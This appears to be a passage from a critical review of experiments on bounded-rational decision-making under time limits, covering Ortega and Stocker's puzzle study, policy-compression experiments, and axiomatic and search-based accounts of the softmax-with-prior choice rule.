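Ortega and Stocker chose logical formulas because solving one takes computation, unlike estimating a quantity. But their subjects had practised the same four puzzles throughout the training, and one reviewer thought that the short trials tested memory more than decision-making. A subject who remembers a puzzle's solution doesn't have to compute it. The flat utilities for the unpractised control puzzle fit this suspicion, since people who were reasoning out the answers should have made some progress on a new puzzle too. Recall is compatible with the choice rule, because remembering also takes time, but β may then measure how far a subject has got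 in recognising a picture.

One reviewer suggested that subjects may have been guessing. A cue warned them when a trial was about to end, and it may have made them give up and enter a common answer. They would then have fallen back on habit as a tactic, rather than because their deliberation was interrupted. The reviewer accepted that this explanation was compatible with the paper's theme, but considered the effect rather trivial.

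The theory is only that people behave "as if" they were optimising the free energy, so a good fit can't rule out recall or guessing. This "as if" reading answers the objection that anyone who knew the utilities would pick the best answer, but it doesn't explain the mental process by which people decide.

### Solving or guessing

For one kind of puzzle, the choice rule gives exactly the same probabilities as a mixture of solving and guessing. Suppose that the right answer has a utility of 1 and a prior probability of p, and that every other answer has a utility of 0. The rule then gives each wrong answer the probability P(y)/Z, where

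Z = 1 − p + pe^β

Now imagine a person who solves the puzzle with probability s and otherwise guesses from habit. This person gives each wrong answer with probability (1 − s)P(y). The two accounts agree on every answer if

s = 1 − 1/Z

In the three-answer example, where the right answer C had a prior of 0.2, this means that the person solves the puzzle 26% of the time at β = 1 and 79% of the time at β = 3, and guesses otherwise. At β = 3, the probability of answering C is therefore 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.20, or 0.83, the same as under the choice rule. No amount of data on such a puzzle could distinguish a person who weighs utility against information from one who either solves the puzzle or guesses.

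Only differences among the wrong answers can distinguish the choice rule from the explanation that people either solve the problem or guess. If B were worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the choice rule would make B 0.6 times as likely as A at β = 0, about equally likely at β = 1 and 2.7 times as likely at β = 3. If people either solved or guessed, the ratio would stay at 0.6 throughout.

Ortega and Stocker did find such a difference, since the most common solution had low utility on puzzles where it was wrong. But because their prior included the correct choices, subjects who were only solving or guessing could produce the same result. A person might solve 80% of puzzles and otherwise pick evenly among the eight answers. The most common solution would then make up about 40% of this person's choices overall but only 2.5% on a puzzle where it is wrong, so its fitted utility has to account for a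 sixteenfold drop. An answer that is never correct would make up 2.5% in both cases, with no drop to account for. The two fitted utilities would differ sharply, although the person treats both answers alike when guessing.

A better test would compare how often people give two different wrong answers to the same puzzle under each of the three time limits. In the earlier formula, some wrong answers fail one of the six patches and others fail three. A person who checks two patches at random and keeps any answer that matches both will keep an answer with one failure two times in three, and an answer with three failures one time in five. After four patches, the chances are one in three and zero. If people are working through the puzzle, near misses should therefore make up a growing share of their errors as time increases. If they are recalling or guessing, their habits would produce the same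 mix of errors at every time limit. Ortega and Stocker did not report this comparison.

### Habits built in by design

Later experimenters improved on the 2016 study by creating the habit themselves. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them learn by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. They define a policy as the probabilities with which a person takes each action in each situation. Its complexity is the mutual information between situation and choice, which Ortega and Stocker also calculated. A person with limited capacity has to compress the policy by letting the choice depend less on the picture.

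The best policy at a given level of complexity follows the formula that Ortega and Stocker used, with each key's average reward as the utility. The prior is the overall frequency with which the person presses each key.

Lai and Gershman tested time pressure with a task in which one key was right for two of the three pictures, so it became the common choice. Subjects had two seconds to respond in one block and one second in another. With less time, policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations (the average change divided by the spread of the changes across subjects) and reward fell by 0.49. With less time, they also pressed the common key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. For the other two pictures, Lai and Gershman tracked the second-best key, which was not the common one, and found no reliable change in how often subjects pressed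 it.

If time pressure only lowered β in a softmax rule, people would normally press the second-best key more often for all three pictures. The extra errors appeared only where the habitual key was also the second-best one, which is good evidence for a prior. The formal comparison with other models is weaker evidence. One rival was a standard softmax learner and the other added a working memory, but neither had a mechanism for time pressure, so both predicted no change. A softmax model with a separate β for each time limit would have been a fairer comparison.

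Two other tasks in the study showed that habit influenced choices, without changing the time limit. When two keys were equally good for a picture, subjects preferred the one that was also right for other pictures, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations for the two pictures tested. When one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, subjects who made errors on the others pressed its key more often, though the effects were only 0.25 and 0.15. Because the experimenters controlled which key was common, these results avoid much of the circularity in Ortega and Stocker's estimate of the prior.

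But they don't exclude the mixture, because a person who either knows the right key or presses a habitual one would also make errors towards the common key. The time-pressure result has another problem, which Lai and Gershman acknowledge. Their subjects learned the pictures under the same time limit they were tested under, so the one-second trials may reflect poorer learning as well as less time to use what people had learned. Ortega and Stocker had avoided this by training everyone with ten seconds per puzzle.

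### Deadlines that people know in advance

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, reduced the learning problem by showing subjects the right keys before training and again before the first test block. Each of six pictures had its own number key. Subjects earned 1 point for pressing the right key, lost 0.18 for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for missing the deadline. A seventh, safe key always earned 0.2. Subjects completed 96 trials at each of three deadlines (0.5, 1 and 2 seconds) and knew the deadline before each block began. The analysis covered 75 of the 101 people recruited and excluded the other 26, who had missed the deadline at least 20 times. This exclusion probably removed many of the people who coped worst with time pressure.

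Shorter deadlines led to simpler policies, lower rewards, more use of the safe key and fewer different keys. If the regressions measured the deadline in seconds, as seems likely, their slopes imply that subjects given 0.5 seconds instead of 2 used about 1.1 fewer bits and two fewer keys, and pressed the safe key about 46 percentage points more often. Knowing the right key for every picture would take log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

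The safe key reveals an important difference between this theory and Ortega and Stocker's. In policy compression, the prior isn't a fixed habit that the person brings to the problem. It is the average of the person's own policy over all the situations, and it has to be consistent with that policy:

P(a) = Σ P(s) P(a|s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The policy and the prior depend on each other, so Liu and Gershman calculate each from the other repeatedly until neither changes. With no capacity, the resulting policy is to always take the action with the highest average reward.

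In Ortega and Stocker's task, pressing a number key without looking at the picture is right one time in six and earns less than 0.02 points on average, while the safe key earns 0.2. Someone who solved every trial correctly would never press the safe key, so a rule that uses that person's habits as a fixed prior predicts random number keys under time pressure. Subjects instead moved to the safe key, which favours a prior that adapts to the deadline, although they had practised at each deadline and could have formed a separate habit for each.

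Liu and Gershman contrast their approach with theories that penalise departures from a fixed, usually uniform, default. But Ortega and Stocker's prior was also an average of each subject's own choices, so the practical difference is smaller than this contrast suggests. Policy compression allows a different average for each deadline, which subjects in the 2016 experiment could not prepare.

Announcing the deadline allows the planning that Ortega and Stocker tried to exclude. A subject who knows that only half a second is available can decide before the block starts to press the safe key unless the picture is easy. Liu and Gershman interpret the results as meta-reasoning. They found that people who had been more accurate in training later used more complex policies (a correlation of 0.79) and more keys (0.33), as if they were choosing how much to attempt. This doesn't answer the regress argument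 against defining limited rationality through meta-reasoning, but it makes it hard to maintain that people don't reason this way when they have the chance.

Thirteen of the 75 subjects used most of the keys with little regard for the picture and earned less than they would have from the safe key alone. Liu and Gershman got the same main results without these subjects, and suggest that they remembered poorly what each key was worth. The subjects' behaviour is closer to the random guessing of the softmax rule than to a return to a useful habit.

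The reaching experiment in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* also used announced limits. Ten people moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets. They had to start moving either within 300 milliseconds or within a shorter limit set for each person, and the movement always lasted 300 milliseconds. Reaction times averaged 202 milliseconds under the longer limit and 154 under the shorter one. The endpoints carried 1.56 bits of information about the target under the longer limit and 1.42 under the shorter one, or about 3 more bits per extra second of planning. After correcting for the hits possible with no information, subjects achieved on average more than 90% of the hit rate that the theory allows for the information they used.

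When one target appeared more often than the rest, subjects hit the targets about as often as before while using only 1.01 to 1.09 bits, as they should if they had a useful prior. But the experimenters point out that most models of decision-making predict better performance with more time, so the effect of the time limit is weak evidence for this theory in particular. They also explain why a prior is hard to observe directly. An experimenter could mix in trials with almost no time to think, but subjects might then fail to respond instead of responding from habit.

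### What a single β leaves out

The theory represents every limit on deliberation by one number. Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, found a case where this fails. Sixteen people sorted panels of symbols into two classes, with time limits of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. Three groups of symbols served as features: one was more common in the first class, one appeared in every panel of the second class but only 62% of those in the first, and one was equally common in both.

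Subjects were right 52% of the time with one second, 62% with three and 64% with five. The best possible score was 80%, because the features did not fully determine the class. Subjects relied almost entirely on the first of the two useful features when they had one second, and combined both when they had more time.

The ordinary choice rule can't reproduce this change. Its information cost depends only on the final choice, so lowering β weakens the influence of both useful features together. Lindig-León and colleagues built a model with a separate information channel for each feature and another for the final choice. Each feature has its own information cost, so the model can drop a feature that adds little to the score. This model predicted held-out choices better than the ordinary rule (p = 0.028) and was the only one they tried that reproduced the concentration on one feature. The statistical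 margin is modest, with 16 subjects, but failing to reproduce the change in which features people used is a more serious problem for the ordinary rule than its slightly worse fit.

Their estimates also give some evidence of how β grows with the time limit. In the single-channel model, β averaged 0.78 at one second, 1.76 at three and 1.88 at five. It levelled off faster than a logarithm would, but the estimates varied widely between subjects. The time limit also doesn't always match how long people think, since those given five seconds used only about 2.3.

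A hurried person may also repeat the last choice. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, gave 99 people 40 rounds of a game in which they chose repeatedly among four options with unknown average payoffs. They had 400 milliseconds per choice in half the rounds and unlimited time in the rest. Time pressure raised the odds of repeating the previous choice by 40% and made repetition depend less on that choice's payoff. It also made subjects less willing to try options they knew little about.

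The keys changed places at random in every round, so the tendency to repeat the last choice can't be a habit built up over the whole experiment. Wu and colleagues modelled it with a softmax rule that adds a bonus to the last choice, which works like a prior favouring whatever the person just did. The bonus multiplied the odds of the last choice by about 4.9 without a time limit and 6.8 with one, while the weight on value fell by about a fifth. In Ortega and Stocker's rule only β should change with time, but here the bonus also grew.

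In the 2016 data, repeating the previous answer could easily be mistaken for relying on a prior. If the puzzles came in random order, a subject who did this whenever time ran out would give each answer in proportion to its overall frequency, as the estimated prior predicts. One could check whether errors matched the previous answer more often than those frequencies predict. Ortega and Stocker instead assumed that choices on different trials were independent.

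### Axioms for choice under a deadline

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues approached the same formula from the opposite direction, by asking which patterns of choice would justify using it. They write the probability of option a after time t as proportional to

exp{u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)}

This is Ortega and Stocker's rule in other symbols. The term α(a) is the logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant that cancels, and 1/λ(t) is β. In this version, the utility is a stable fact about the person's tastes that the person is still trying to discover. People sometimes fail to pick the best option because they haven't found out which it is, and this answers the reviewer's objection better than "as if" alone.

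Two requirements, together with some technical conditions, guarantee the formula. First, at any given deadline, the odds between two options must not depend on which others are available. Second, if deliberation has shifted the odds more in favour of a over b than of c over d, longer deliberation must not reverse that order. Ortega and Stocker always offered the same eight answers, so their experiment could not test the first requirement.

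It could have tested how the odds change with time, even without an estimate of the prior. Let L(t) be the logarithm of the odds between two answers to the same puzzle at time limit t. Under the formula, L(t) equals the log-odds in the prior plus β(t) times the difference in utility. Subtracting one time limit from another removes the prior, and taking a ratio removes the utilities:

[L(5) − L(2.5)] / [L(2.5) − L(1.25)] = [β(5) − β(2.5)] / [β(2.5) − β(1.25)]

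The right side doesn't depend on the particular answers, so the ratio should be the same for every pair of answers whose odds change, and for every puzzle. If β rises with the logarithm of time, the ratio should be 1. The softmax rule makes the same prediction, so this test can't show that people have a prior, but it would show whether one β for each duration is enough. Neither paper reports this test.

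Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe a search that would produce such choices. A person starts with a candidate from the prior and compares it with another option by accumulating noisy evidence until the difference reaches a threshold. The winner becomes the new candidate, and the person repeats the process until the deadline. After enough comparisons, the choice probabilities approach the formula, with the threshold in place of β. In simulated choices among eight snacks, with no initial habit and thresholds taken from an earlier experiment, deadlines of 4 and 12 seconds were long enough for the probabilities to match the formula almost perfectly.

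This mechanism suits experiments with known deadlines, because people can lower the threshold when they expect little time. Wu and colleagues found lower thresholds under time pressure when they fitted an evidence-accumulation model to their own data. The mechanism is less suited to Ortega and Stocker's experiment, where the threshold could not depend on a duration that subjects didn't know. With a fixed threshold, a very early interruption would leave a person with the habitual candidate, and a late one would produce choices close to the formula, but the choices in between would not necessarily follow the exponential rule.
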